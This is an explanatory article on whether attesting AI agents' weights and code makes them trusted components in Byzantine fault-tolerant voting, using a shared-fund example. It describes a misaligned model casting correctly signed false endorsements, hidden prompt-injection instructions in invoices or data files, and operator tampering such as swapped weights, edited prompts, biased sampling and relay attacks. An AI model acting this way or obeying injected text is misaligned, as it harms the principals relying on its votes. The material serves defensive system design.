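# Does attesting an AI agent's weights and code make it a trusted component, or is it still a Byzantine one?

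## What are Byzantine faults, trusted components and attestation?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of distributed computing that studies how a group of computers can reach common decisions when some of them may fail in any way, including by sending false information to the others. Remote attestation is a computer security technique that lets a machine prove to a remote party which software it is running. Both apply when the group consists of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts through software tools, and each agent can prove which model it runs.

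Suppose several firms share a warehouse and pay into a common fund for its upkeep. Each firm runs one AI agent. When an invoice comes in, every agent compares it with the contract and sends the other agents a signed vote for or against payment. Once a set number of agents have approved, the money leaves the fund. Each agent keeps its own copy of the list of approved payments, so the fund still works when one firm's machine is down. No firm can look inside another firm's machine. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this kind of arrangement "federated governance", in which several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and none controls the whole.

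In distributed-systems terms, each agent is a replica, one of several participants that run the same service so that it keeps working if some of them fail. The quorum is the number of matching votes needed to release a payment. An agent's operator is the firm that runs it and controls its machine, prompt and inputs.

### Kinds of fault and the size of the group

How hard a fault is to tolerate depends on what the failed replica can still do. In a crash fault, the replica stops and sends nothing more. In an omission fault, it keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. In neither case does it send a wrong message. In a Byzantine fault, the replica can do anything, including staying silent, sending false votes or colluding with other faulty replicas. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around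 an enemy city who have to agree on a plan by messenger, while the traitors among them "may do anything they wish".

Let n be the number of agents in the group and f the number of faulty ones it must tolerate. On a network without guaranteed delivery times, nobody can tell a dead agent from a slow one, so a group that waited for every vote might wait forever. It must therefore be able to decide on n − f votes. If crashes are the only faults, the only other requirement is that any two quorums, or sets of n − f agents, share a member. Otherwise one quorum could promise the last of the money to a roofer while another promised it to an electrician. Two quorums are certain to overlap only if 2(n − f) > n, that is, if n > 2f, so the smallest such group has 2f+1 members. Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) note in *Vivisecting the Dissection* that widely used protocols such as Paxos and Raft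 tolerate crashes at this size. Tolerating omissions requires no extra agents, because agents on a network that can delay messages without limit must already cope with messages that do not arrive.

Tolerating Byzantine faults takes more replicas than tolerating crashes. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. The group again has to go ahead after n − f replies, since f replicas may be faulty and silent. But the silent replicas may be correct and merely slow, in which case all f faulty replicas are among those that answered. The correct replies have to outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f and a smallest group of 3f+1. The quorum in such a group is 2f+1. Any two quorums then share at least f+1 members, at least one of which is correct and will not vote for two conflicting payments. To tolerate one faulty agent, the firms need four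 agents if the fault is Byzantine and three if it is a crash. To tolerate two, they need seven and five respectively.

Lamport and his co-authors proved that a group of generals who send plain messages needs at least 3m+1 members to withstand m traitors, and that unforgeable signed messages remove this limit. Their result assumes that a general can detect a missing message, which is impossible when delivery times have no upper limit. In that setting, Castro and Liskov's protocol still needs at least 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, even though the replicas sign their messages.

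The counts also depend on f being a realistic limit on the number of faulty replicas. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. They say that, under attack, this requires replicas to have different implementations of the service and the operating system, different root passwords and different administrators. A flaw common to all replicas can push the number of faults past f at once, and the counts then no longer guarantee anything.

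### Equivocation and trusted components

A faulty participant equivocates when it tells different participants conflicting things although the protocol requires it to tell them all the same thing. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be applied to the fund. There are three agents, A, B and C, of which A is faulty, and a payment needs two votes. A proposes to B that the fund pay the roofer, proposes to C that the same money go to the electrician, and votes for each proposal. B now holds two matching votes out of three, and so does C. Both have followed the rules, but their lists of approved payments now differ. Adding a fourth agent prevents this because the quorum rises to three, and the two conflicting payments could then both be approved only if some correct agent voted for both.

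The alternative is to make equivocation impossible. A trusted component is a part of a participant that the design assumes can fail only by stopping. In a hybrid fault model, the rest of the participant may be Byzantine. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) calls the resulting failures "partially-Byzantine": the rest of the machine may behave arbitrarily, but the trusted part keeps following its programming. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (Lawniczak and Distler, 2025) finds that some designs trust a whole virtualization layer, while others trust only a log or a counter. A counter can give each outgoing message the next number in a sequence and sign the two together, so that no two messages have the same number. *uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) explains that 2f+1 replicas are enough even against Byzantine faults if equivocation is impossible and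 any recipient can pass signatures on for others to check. It adds that the trusted part should be as small as possible, because small, simple components are less likely to contain bugs and security holes. The firms could then run the fund with three agents and a counter in each.

A component is "trusted" if the designer has chosen to rely on it, so that the protocol's guarantee fails if the component misbehaves. It is "trustworthy" if that reliance is justified. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, similarly distinguishes between trust, a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness, a quality of that system which can inform the choice. For example, a counter that a protocol relies on is trusted but not trustworthy if it has an undiscovered bug. Bessani and his co-authors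 want trust to be justified by a component that has its own resources, resists tampering, and has been verified and validated. They also object that many protocols built on off-the-shelf security hardware don't state the properties they require of it, a gap that designers may discover too late.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Much of the hardware that could supply these grounds is already on sale. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that runs code which the machine's own operator cannot read or alter. Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions of it. Remote attestation lets somebody at a distance find out what such an area contains. In outline it goes like this:

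1. The operator loads a program and its data into the TEE.
2. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes even one character. This hash is the measurement.
3. A distant party, the verifier, asks for a report and sends a random number along with the request, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The hardware puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
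5. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. If it holds, the report comes from genuine hardware.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the two match, the program in the TEE is the one it had in mind.

Real systems often work in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and this program measures the core of the operating system before handing over to it. Each layer is measured by the one beneath it, except the lowest, for which the verifier has only the manufacturer's assurance. This is why engineers speak of a "root of trust".

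The party that checks an attestation report need not be the one that uses the result. In the shared fund, each firm could verify the other firms' reports itself, or all the firms could appoint one verifier and act on its findings. Either way, somebody must already have examined the program, decided that it was acceptable and published its hash as the expected value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of expected values is and how far one trusts the vendor.

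*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof that the expected program is running and not a modified one. An approved program that has a defect will therefore pass attestation with the defect still in it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in passing when they write of systems verified to be in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

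### What an agent consists of

It is fairly clear what to hash for a counter, but an agent has more parts. Reid and colleagues break an agent down into a model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" of tools, memory and other services. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built Omega, a system for running agents inside TEEs. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, they stress that these pieces come from different parties and that usually no single party controls them all. Six parts matter for the agents that vote on the fund.

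| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which turn a text into probabilities for the next word | The model's developer, sometimes with a small set of extra weights from the firm that builds the agent |
| Surrounding program | Passes text to the model, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results | The agent's developer or the operator |
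| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of every task | The agent's developer or the operator |
| Memory | Brings notes and records from earlier tasks back before the model | Builds up in use, often in a separate storage service |
| Tools | Look up the contract, search the supplier register, file the vote | Outside providers and the operator |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the program picks one word from the model's probabilities, and with how much chance | The operator |

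A change to any of the six can change a vote. A vote would change if someone added a line to the system prompt saying that invoices from a certain supplier need not be compared with the contract, and it might change if a tool reported every supplier as registered. If the sampling settings allow randomness, the same agent can approve an invoice on one run and reject it on the next. Castro and Liskov's protocol does not allow this in its replicas, which must always produce the same result from the same state and request.

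### The operator and the model

An agent may vote wrongly because somebody has tampered with it. The firm that runs it controls the machine and might want the fund to pay the firm's own subsidiary. The firm can swap the approved model for another, edit the prompt or replace a tool. None of this affects the agent's signing key, so the other firms' checks on who sent the vote still pass. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a checking layer for agents that work across organisations. It treats these three changes as attacks in their own right, because credentials establish who is calling but not what runs behind the name. Remote attestation directly counters this kind of tampering because an altered part produces a different hash, provided that the measurement covers that part.

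The other possible adversary is the model itself, running exactly as its developer released it. A misaligned model has weights that lead it to act against the intentions of its principals, the people it is supposed to serve. An agent running such a model can approve a payment to the wrong party without anyone tampering with it. Its vote is then a false endorsement, meaning that it is correctly signed, cast once and sent identically to every recipient, but approves an action that should have been rejected.

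*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) opens with a case very like the fund. Several AI validators review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each identifies itself correctly, signs the right message, answers in time and does not equivocate. A quorum approves the request, and the change breaches a boundary meant to separate parts of the system. He and Yu are concerned with errors, perhaps spread by a shared model or shared evidence, whereas a misaligned model would be pursuing a goal. The other participants would see the same message in both cases. In He and Yu's comparison of fault types, a crashed or omitting participant can neither equivocate nor falsely endorse, a Byzantine one can do both, and these validators can falsely endorse but not equivocate. He and Yu call such a participant "honest" to mean only that it follows the voting protocol, not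 that its judgement is sound.

Older theory had little reason to separate following the algorithm from judging correctly. If every correct replica runs the same deterministic check on an invoice, a replica that follows the algorithm also judges the invoice correctly. The Byzantine generals problem contains a hint of the difficulty. It requires that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and his co-authors remark that the second condition is hard to formalize because it requires defining a bad plan, and they do not attempt to do so.

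Outsiders can also take control of an agent without altering it. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on shared scientific computers that read instructions an attacker has hidden in a data file. The agent has valid credentials and permissions but acts for the attacker. An invoice with a hidden instruction in its small print could do the same to every agent that votes on the fund. For attestation, this case is the same as the untouched model, because the program, weights and prompt all still match their expected values.

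### Three things to attest

People use "attestation" for several kinds of assurance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness, which are very different from a signed hash of what a machine has loaded. For the agents in the fund, it helps to distinguish three things.

Identity attestation is proof of which weights, code and configuration an agent runs. Omega provides this proof by combining measurements of the agent's parts into one attested identity. Bodea and colleagues treat each part as untrusted until the system has measured it. After that, they assume it "behaves according to its attested measurement", though they also place policy checks on the agent's actions.

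Message-path attestation proves that a message came from a given agent, was not altered, and has a fixed place in a single sequence. The trusted counter provides this proof, which does not cover whether the message was sensible to send.

Behaviour attestation is proof that a test result, a safety filter's execution or an observed action met a stated rule. Li and colleagues built one such system, AEGIS. A monitor on each machine records which files an agent opens, which tools it calls and where it sends data. The monitor signs these records at regular intervals, and a central verifier compares them with limits derived from the agent's task.

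One view is that attesting an agent's weights, code and messages makes the whole agent a trusted component, so 2f+1 such agents can safely run the fund. The opposing view is that a measurement identifies which model is running but doesn't establish how it will vote, so the agent remains a Byzantine participant even if its report is valid.

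## What does securing only the message path achieve?

In the three-agent fund, a faulty agent A can split the other two by sending B a signed vote for the roofer and C a signed vote for the electrician. When B and C next exchange messages, A's two signatures prove that A cheated, but by then B's and C's lists already differ. B and C could not safely have waited to compare votes before acting, because either might have crashed.

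Message-path attestation prevents this split without requiring a fourth agent. How much else it prevents depends on what the agents are trying to agree on and whether anyone can check the program that produced the messages.

### The trusted counter

The first design to need only 2f+1 replicas relied on a trusted component distributed across the machines. Bessani and colleagues trace how later designs reduced this to an append-only log inside each replica and then to a single counter. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) describes one such counter, TrInc, in terms of two functions. *Attest* takes a number and a message. If the number is higher than any the counter has used, the function returns a signed statement containing the message, its number and the previous number used. Otherwise it returns nothing. *CheckAttestation* lets any other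 agent confirm that a particular agent's counter produced the statement.

Suppose the agents count a vote only if it comes with such a statement. A has its counter sign the vote for the roofer as number 1. The counter can't use number 1 again, so it signs the vote for the electrician as number 2, and the statement shows that number 1 came before it. A sends number 1 to B and number 2 to C. C can see that it is missing number 1, so it puts number 2 aside. B then passes number 1 on to C, and C records a vote for the roofer. When B and C come to number 2, they disregard it because they know that A has already committed the money. If A never releases number 1, nobody acts on number 2 either, and the effect is the same as if A had crashed.

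The counter is of little use unless B relays A's message. *Let It TEE* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2023) uses a broadcast scheme in which each correct process relays a message once. The process rejects any message with an invalid signature or a number it has already received from that sender.

Checking for gaps works even when the conflicting statements lie far apart. Bessani and colleagues consider a leader that signs contradictory statements under numbers 47 and 55. Followers that never receive number 47 stop at 46. Those that receive 47 but not 55 stop at 54, and those that receive both find the contradiction and ignore the leader from then on. No two correct followers accept different statements, but each has to read everything the leader has signed and check it for contradictions.

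Other designs avoid this search by tying each signature to a context instead of a running number. The trusted component signs only one statement per context, which might be "A's vote on invoice 31". C can then accept A's vote as soon as it arrives, because no other validly signed vote by A on that invoice can exist. The trusted component has to include some of the protocol's rules to do this, which makes it somewhat larger.

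Both designs give the same protection whoever is at fault. If the counter is sound, neither a dishonest operator nor a misaligned model can obtain two statements with the same counter number.

However, a counter does not make messages arrive. Ben-David and Nayak consider two correct agents that send each other a message in the same round. They prove that, in a group with n > 2f and f > 1, counters cannot ensure that at least one receives the other's message before moving on. Shared memory can ensure this if each agent writes in its own area and then reads everyone else's, because whichever agent writes later will find the other's message. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that reaches Byzantine agreement with 2f+1 processes using this kind of memory and no counter. The method needs hardware that lets one machine read and write another's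 memory directly, which suits a single data centre better than several firms that keep their machines apart.

### Why the counter needs signatures

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, showed that the saving in replicas does not come from the counter alone. They define non-equivocation as follows. A process p sends each message m with a key k, which is a natural number, and valid_p(k, m) is true if k validates m and p generated the pair. Non-equivocation guarantees that

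valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

In words, one key never validates two different messages from the same process. Clement and colleagues distinguish this from transferable authentication, which means that if B can verify a message from A, B can pass it to C and C can verify it too. Digital signatures are transferable in this way, but authentication codes based on a secret that A shares separately with each recipient are not, because C cannot check the code that A made for B.

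They then prove that a system with only one of the two properties still requires n > 3f on a network with unlimited delays. The proofs use groups of f processes, but a reader can follow them with just three agents, one of which is faulty.

Suppose the system has non-equivocation but not transferable authentication. A is correct and sends everyone a vote for the roofer, but its message to C is delayed. B is faulty and tells C that A voted for the electrician. C has to believe B, because A could really have voted for the electrician and crashed after B recorded the vote. In that case, C would have only B's report, and the two surviving agents would end up with different records unless C followed it. C can't tell the two situations apart. B has not equivocated, since it sends the same messages it would have sent in the other situation.

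Signatures without non-equivocation still let A send conflicting votes to B and C. Each holds a vote that A really signed and that neither B nor C could have forged. But while the network delays messages between B and C, each has to allow that the other may have crashed, so it acts on the vote it has.

With both properties, B cannot forge A's signature on a vote, and A cannot sign two votes under one number. Clement and colleagues prove their bounds for reliable broadcast, the task of getting the same version of one sender's message to all correct processes. The bounds also apply to the harder tasks of consensus and service replication.

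### Turning a crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine-tolerant one

The same paper gives a general translation that turns any protocol tolerating f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults with the same number of processes. A crash-tolerant protocol assumes that every message is one the sender's program would have sent. The translation makes this assumption hold by wrapping the protocol in a layer that filters incoming messages.

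Each outgoing message carries its number, its content, the full record of what the sender has received and sent so far, and a signature. The receiver then does the following:

1. It verifies the signature.
2. It checks that the message's number matches the length of the sender's records.
3. It checks the authenticity of every message in those records.
4. It starts a fresh copy of the sender's program from the initial state, feeds it the recorded inputs, and confirms that the outputs match what the sender sent.
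5. It applies the same checks to each message the sender had received, then to the messages behind those, and so on back to the start.
6. If everything passes, it hands the message to the original protocol. Otherwise the protocol never sees the message.

A process that breaks the rules therefore looks to the others like one that has stopped sending messages. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* names the two kinds of fault that this deals with. An equivocation fault is making conflicting statements, which the counter deals with. An evasion fault is sending a message that could not follow from the messages received, such as an announcement that the quorum approved a payment when only one vote had come in. Replaying the sender's program deals with evasion.

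Replay would not be enough without the counter. A dishonest sender could run its program twice on different inputs and send one result to B and the other to C, and both would pass a replay. An earlier translation required messages to arrive in the order sent, but Clement and colleagues found that this didn't rule out the double run. Their own translation does, because only one of the two histories can fit in a single sequence of numbers.

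Messages grow quickly under this method because each one contains earlier messages, which contain still earlier ones. If three agents each broadcast one unabbreviated message per round, message size quadruples every round, and a message in the tenth round contains about 262,000 message bodies. Clement and colleagues call their scheme "clearly not a practical strategy" and suggest reusing past checks and agreeing on checkpoints. Ben-David, Chan and Shi returned to the problem in 2022 with *Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols*. Leinweber and Hartenstein cite both works for the result that any crash-tolerant protocol on such a network can be made to withstand Byzantine faults, and say the proposed translations add either polynomial or exponential running time.

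Protocols designed around a counter from the start can avoid replay. Leinweber and Hartenstein adapted an existing protocol in which every message has to cite messages from the previous round. In their version, a message is valid if it cites messages from more than half of the group, which any recipient can check from the message itself. The quorum falls from 2f+1 of 3f+1 processes to a simple majority of 2f+1 processes, and each message grows only by a counter value and a signature. The checks cover the structure of the messages but not the merits of the client requests inside them.

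### Agreeing, and agreeing on the right thing

For the fund, it matters both that the agents reach the same decision and that it is the one the correct agents wanted. A counter helps much less with the second.

Aguilera and colleagues prove their result for weak Byzantine agreement, which requires that no two correct processes decide differently, that all correct processes eventually decide, and that if no process is faulty, the decision is a value that one of them proposed. Once a single agent is faulty, the last condition no longer applies. Two correct agents could then both want to reject an invoice, and the group could still pay it without violating weak agreement.

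Strong agreement adds that if all correct processes propose the same value, the group must decide on it. Ben-David and Nayak count only the inputs of correct processes as valid, but the two definitions are equivalent for a yes-or-no vote. Strong agreement requires n > 3f on a network with unlimited delays, even with counters and signatures.

An example with three agents shows why. A votes to pay, B votes to reject, and C is slow. A and B cannot wait for C, which may have crashed, so they must decide without it, and both must make the same decision. Suppose they pay. If A was faulty and C was correct but slow and in favour of rejecting, B would have received the same messages and still paid, even though both correct agents wanted to reject. If they reject instead, the same problem arises when B is faulty and C is correct but slow and in favour of paying. In each case the faulty agent causes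 the problem just by voting the wrong way, without equivocating, forging a signature or departing from the protocol.

A fourth agent resolves this. Any decision then needs at least three votes, so correct agents who agree always outnumber the faulty one. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) gives a similar argument for a group of 2f, where half the members propose one value, half propose the other, and either half could be faulty. If messages arrive within a known time, 2f+1 members with signatures are enough for strong agreement, so the possibility of delay raises the number to 3f+1. Better hardware for preventing equivocation does not lower this number. Alon, Merritt and colleagues (2005), in *Tight Bounds for Shared Memory Systems Accessed by Byzantine Processes*, found 3f+1 to be the best possible bound for strong agreement even when all processes share memory that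 nobody can overwrite. Ben-David and Nayak add that the bound holds even if faulty processes can only crash.

Aguilera and colleagues collected the known results for different combinations of assumptions:

| Delivery times | Transferable signatures | Non-equivocation | Kind of agreement | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | Yes | No | Strong | 2f+1 |
| Known limit | No | No | Strong | 3f+1 |
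| No limit | Yes | No | Weak | 3f+1 |
| No limit | No | Yes | Weak | 3f+1 |
| No limit | Yes | Yes | Weak | 2f+1 |
| No limit | Yes | Yes | Strong | 3f+1 |

Weak agreement is enough for many replicated services. The replicas of a database have to agree on the order of clients' requests, and each replica then computes the results with the same program. Replicas don't judge whether a client should have made a request, whereas each of the fund's agents votes according to its own judgement of an invoice. Three agents with counters can keep identical records of who voted for what, but the counters can't guarantee that the outcome follows the judgement of the correct agents.

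Even strong agreement does not help when the correct agents disagree among themselves. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found an example while auditing their own protocol, in which language-model agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient". Two malicious agents then voted "support", creating a tie that the published tie-break rule resolved in favour of "support". Every agent saw the same ten votes, yet the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict. Xu and Ounis fixed this with four lines of code that require a margin of at least one vote.

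### Replaying a language model

The translation by Clement and colleagues assumes that a program given the same inputs will produce the same outputs, but a language model often doesn't. The agents can remove the randomness in its choice of words by fixing the sampling settings and the random seed, but according to *CoRun* (2026), the same prompt can still produce different text.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor also rounds as it adds very long series of numbers, and the order of addition can change from run to run. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the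 model picks, and the text then continues differently from that word on. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measured how often this happened with one model and one input, in ten trials that each compared two repeats with an original run. Sixteen of the twenty repeats matched the original word for word.

In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with routines that always add in the same order, 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B were identical to the last bit, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the overhead to about 34%.

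Engineers have since looked for faster ways to get the same effect. *CoRun* found that deterministic routines made some operations two to six times slower and matrix multiplication up to 36 times slower, so it keeps most of the ordinary fast routines and pads the batches to a constant shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text with the fast routines, replays it in a fixed shape and rolls back if the results differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using deterministic routines throughout training and inference with minimal overhead.

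So exact replay has become practical on a given installation, but replaying another firm's agent on one's own hardware is harder. *Vosti* (2026) specifies and verifies determinism for each request, but only for one fixed deployment. *EigenAI* (2026), which settles disputes over a model's output by running the model again, needs the same model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings. *ReproFuse*, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), however, fixes the order of addition according to the problem's size, not the device. With this change, one kind of network layer gave identical results on three different Nvidia processors for every size tested. The firms in the fund could also agree to buy the same machines.

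Two other approaches do not require an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. Honest output differs from the copy only by rounding noise. Within 300 tokens, or pieces of words, the method distinguished a model almost perfectly from a version with weights compressed to four bits. This works well against a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model all day, but a vote on an invoice may depend on a single word, which gives a statistical test little data.

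Alternatively, the sender can supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out the computation correctly. *Seal, Then Sample* did this for a 70-billion-parameter model by sealing a record of the computation in 163 chunks and proving five of them. One answer took about 13.9 hours. Nearly all of that time was spent producing the record in the exact integer arithmetic that the proof requires, while the sealing and proving took only 21 minutes. This is too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of model calls a day, though a fund that pays its invoices monthly could tolerate it.

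### What replay leaves open

Even for a perfect replay, the other firms need everything the agent read, including the system prompt, the notes in its memory and the answers its tools returned. One of the firms may have a confidential price agreement with the roofer, or may not want competitors to see its instructions for assessing suppliers. The others would also need the weights, which the developers of many leading models do not release. Running the whole agent in a TEE would make the replay unnecessary. In a doctoral thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, Madsen uses TEEs to translate Byzantine faults into omission faults in arbitrary distributed algorithms.

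Clement and colleagues' definition of a valid message has a more basic limit. A valid message has to follow from valid inputs, and they count inputs from outside the group, such as clients' requests, as valid. This is reasonable for a database, where a client is entitled to make requests. For an agent, almost everything that matters comes from outside, including the invoice, the contract and the entry in the supplier register. A dishonest operator could record that the register listed a company as approved when it did not. The replay would start from the false entry, arrive at the same vote for payment and confirm it. The register's provider could prevent this by signing its answers, but somebody would have to arrange that for every source the agent uses.

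A misaligned model passes replay without any falsified input. If its weights lead it to approve a bad invoice, they will approve it again on the receiver's machine. In the terms of *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, the vote is a false endorsement. It is not an equivocation, because the agent made the same statement to everyone, or an evasion, because the statement follows from what the agent had received. The translation therefore passes the vote to the protocol as a valid message.

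### Contradictions in meaning

Counters and signatures work on exact strings of characters, but language-model agents often communicate in sentences, which they may interpret differently. Suppose A sends everyone message 8, "Approved, subject to the warranty terms", and then message 9, "The warranty does not cover the north side of the roof." The counter ensures that B and C have the same two messages in the same order. B takes message 9 as withdrawing the approval, while C takes it as a remark and pays. Their payment records now differ, as they did after A's original trick, even though A told everyone the same thing. A single vague message could have the same effect.

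Ordinary replicas can't diverge like this, because they all interpret a message with the same deterministic program. That program can also detect when two statements conflict, as the followers must do with the numbers 47 and 55 in the example from Bessani and colleagues. With free text, detecting a contradiction takes judgement, and two models may reach different conclusions. Designs that sign one statement per context have a similar problem, because the question each statement answers must be known in advance. The simplest remedy is to give votes a fixed form, with an invoice number and either "pay" or "reject", and to have an ordinary program act only on those votes.

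The reasons given for a vote remain in free text, and Xu and Ounis show how hard it is to detect when they have been corrupted. Their protocol delivers the same set of messages to every honest agent. They tested attacks that corrupted an agent's reasoning but left its verdict unchanged. When set to wrongly reject 5% of honest explanations, a small language model trained to compare sentences caught 0 to 8% of these attacks. A simpler check on the wording caught 38 to 80%. Detection was hard mainly because honest agents given the same evidence explained themselves so differently that the corrupted explanations did not stand out. A tighter output format cut this variation by a factor of twenty, and the attacks then stood out. This matters for the fund if a later auditor or another agent relies on the stated reasons as well as the vote.

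### Agents that fail to finish

All of these protocols assume that a correct participant follows the protocol's steps. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number and a short justification, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as a valid consensus if all honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

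In 600 games without any malicious agents, played by groups of four, eight or sixteen agents using Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. It was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most failed games ran out of time, and very few ended on a wrong number. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

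In a further test, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The malicious agents could propose any number and argue for it, but could not tell different agents different things, forge an identity or suppress messages. The message path was therefore about as secure as a counter and signatures could make it. Even one malicious agent still made success collapse, again mostly because the group never finished. The malicious agents rarely steered the others to an invalid number.

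Both models are small by current standards, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones would do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading models. Berdoz and colleagues also tested only one malicious strategy. Their result is more useful for deciding how to divide the work between the model and ordinary code. Their agents had to notice that they agreed and then vote to stop. In the fund, an ordinary program can collect the signed votes, check their numbers and stop at the quorum, so the model only has to decide how to vote on each invoice. The program then behaves as the protocols require, and any remaining errors are in the votes.

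## What does attesting an agent's weights and code prove?

A firm that wants the fund to pay its own subsidiary can swap, retrain or secretly re-prompt the agent that casts the vote, without forging the vote itself. Identity attestation detects these changes only if the hash covers the part that was altered. Even then, a matching hash justifies trust in the agent only as far as there were good reasons to approve that hash.

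### What has to be hashed

Suppose firm A runs its agent on its own server, using a model whose weights anyone can download. Firm A sends firms B and C a signed report of what it has loaded. Firm A can change anything the report leaves out without B or C noticing.

The lowest part is the firmware, the built-in software that starts the processor and its security features. If the report left it out, A could load an old version with a known security hole and use the hole to alter the agent's memory without changing any of the other hashes. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, therefore require a minimum firmware version and a statement that the debugging interface has been off since startup. A graphics processor has its own firmware and produces its own report. Both reports must answer the same challenge,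 so that A cannot use a graphics processor report from another machine.

Above the firmware are the operating system and the program that surrounds the model. A could leave the model unchanged and edit the few lines that turn its answer into a vote, so that "reject" is sent as "pay". Hashing the program's files at startup detects this edit. But AI systems often use languages such as Python, in which a program can fetch and run more code after startup, and Spina and colleagues warn that startup hashes may miss that code.

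The obvious way for A to tamper with the weights is to substitute a more compliant model. A subtler way is to train the approved model a little further on examples in which the subsidiary's invoices always pass. If A stores the result as a small set of extra weights, the hash of the main file still matches, so the attestation report has to cover the extra weights too. It also has to cover the tokenizer, the table that translates between text and the numbers a model works with. A could alter the table for output so that the number for "reject" prints as "pay".

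Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, which makes them slow to hash at every start. Spina and colleagues instead store them using encryption that detects tampering. The machine gets the key only after passing attestation, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the file. Someone other than A has to hold the key, because whoever holds it could encrypt a different model that would also decrypt without error.

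If the report left out the system prompt, A could use the prompt to exempt a supplier from the contract check. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping prompts and filter rules in separate files. If the prompt is part of the program, editing it still changes the program's hash, but B and C can't tell whether the change is a new instruction or a bug fix.

The tool list should give each tool's name and address. Without the addresses, A could point the agent to a supplier register on A's own server that lists every company as approved. A hash of the list fixes where the agent looks things up, but not the answers it gets.

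Sampling settings are easy to overlook. Many programs for running models have a setting that raises or lowers the probability of specific words, and A could use it to stop the agent from ever outputting "reject". Measuring the settings exposes this. A could also leave the randomness high, give the agent the same invoice ten times and send on only the one approval. Guarding against this requires a fixed random seed or a record of every run.

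An agent's memory changes with every task, so it has no fixed hash to compare. Omega, the system built by Bodea and colleagues, encrypts each entry and numbers it with a trusted counter. If A restores last week's memory to make the agent forget a payment, the entry numbers no longer match the counter.

### Tying the report to the vote

A could keep an untouched agent running just to answer attestation requests and have a different program cast the votes. The report would be genuine but describe the wrong program. Spina and colleagues call this a relay attack. To prevent it, the agent creates a key pair inside the TEE, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed report. B and C accept only votes signed with the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

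Spina and colleagues apply the same idea to the key that secures the network connection. This fails if a device along the way decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as many load balancers do, because the other side then sees the device's key. A signature on the vote itself remains valid after passing through such a device.

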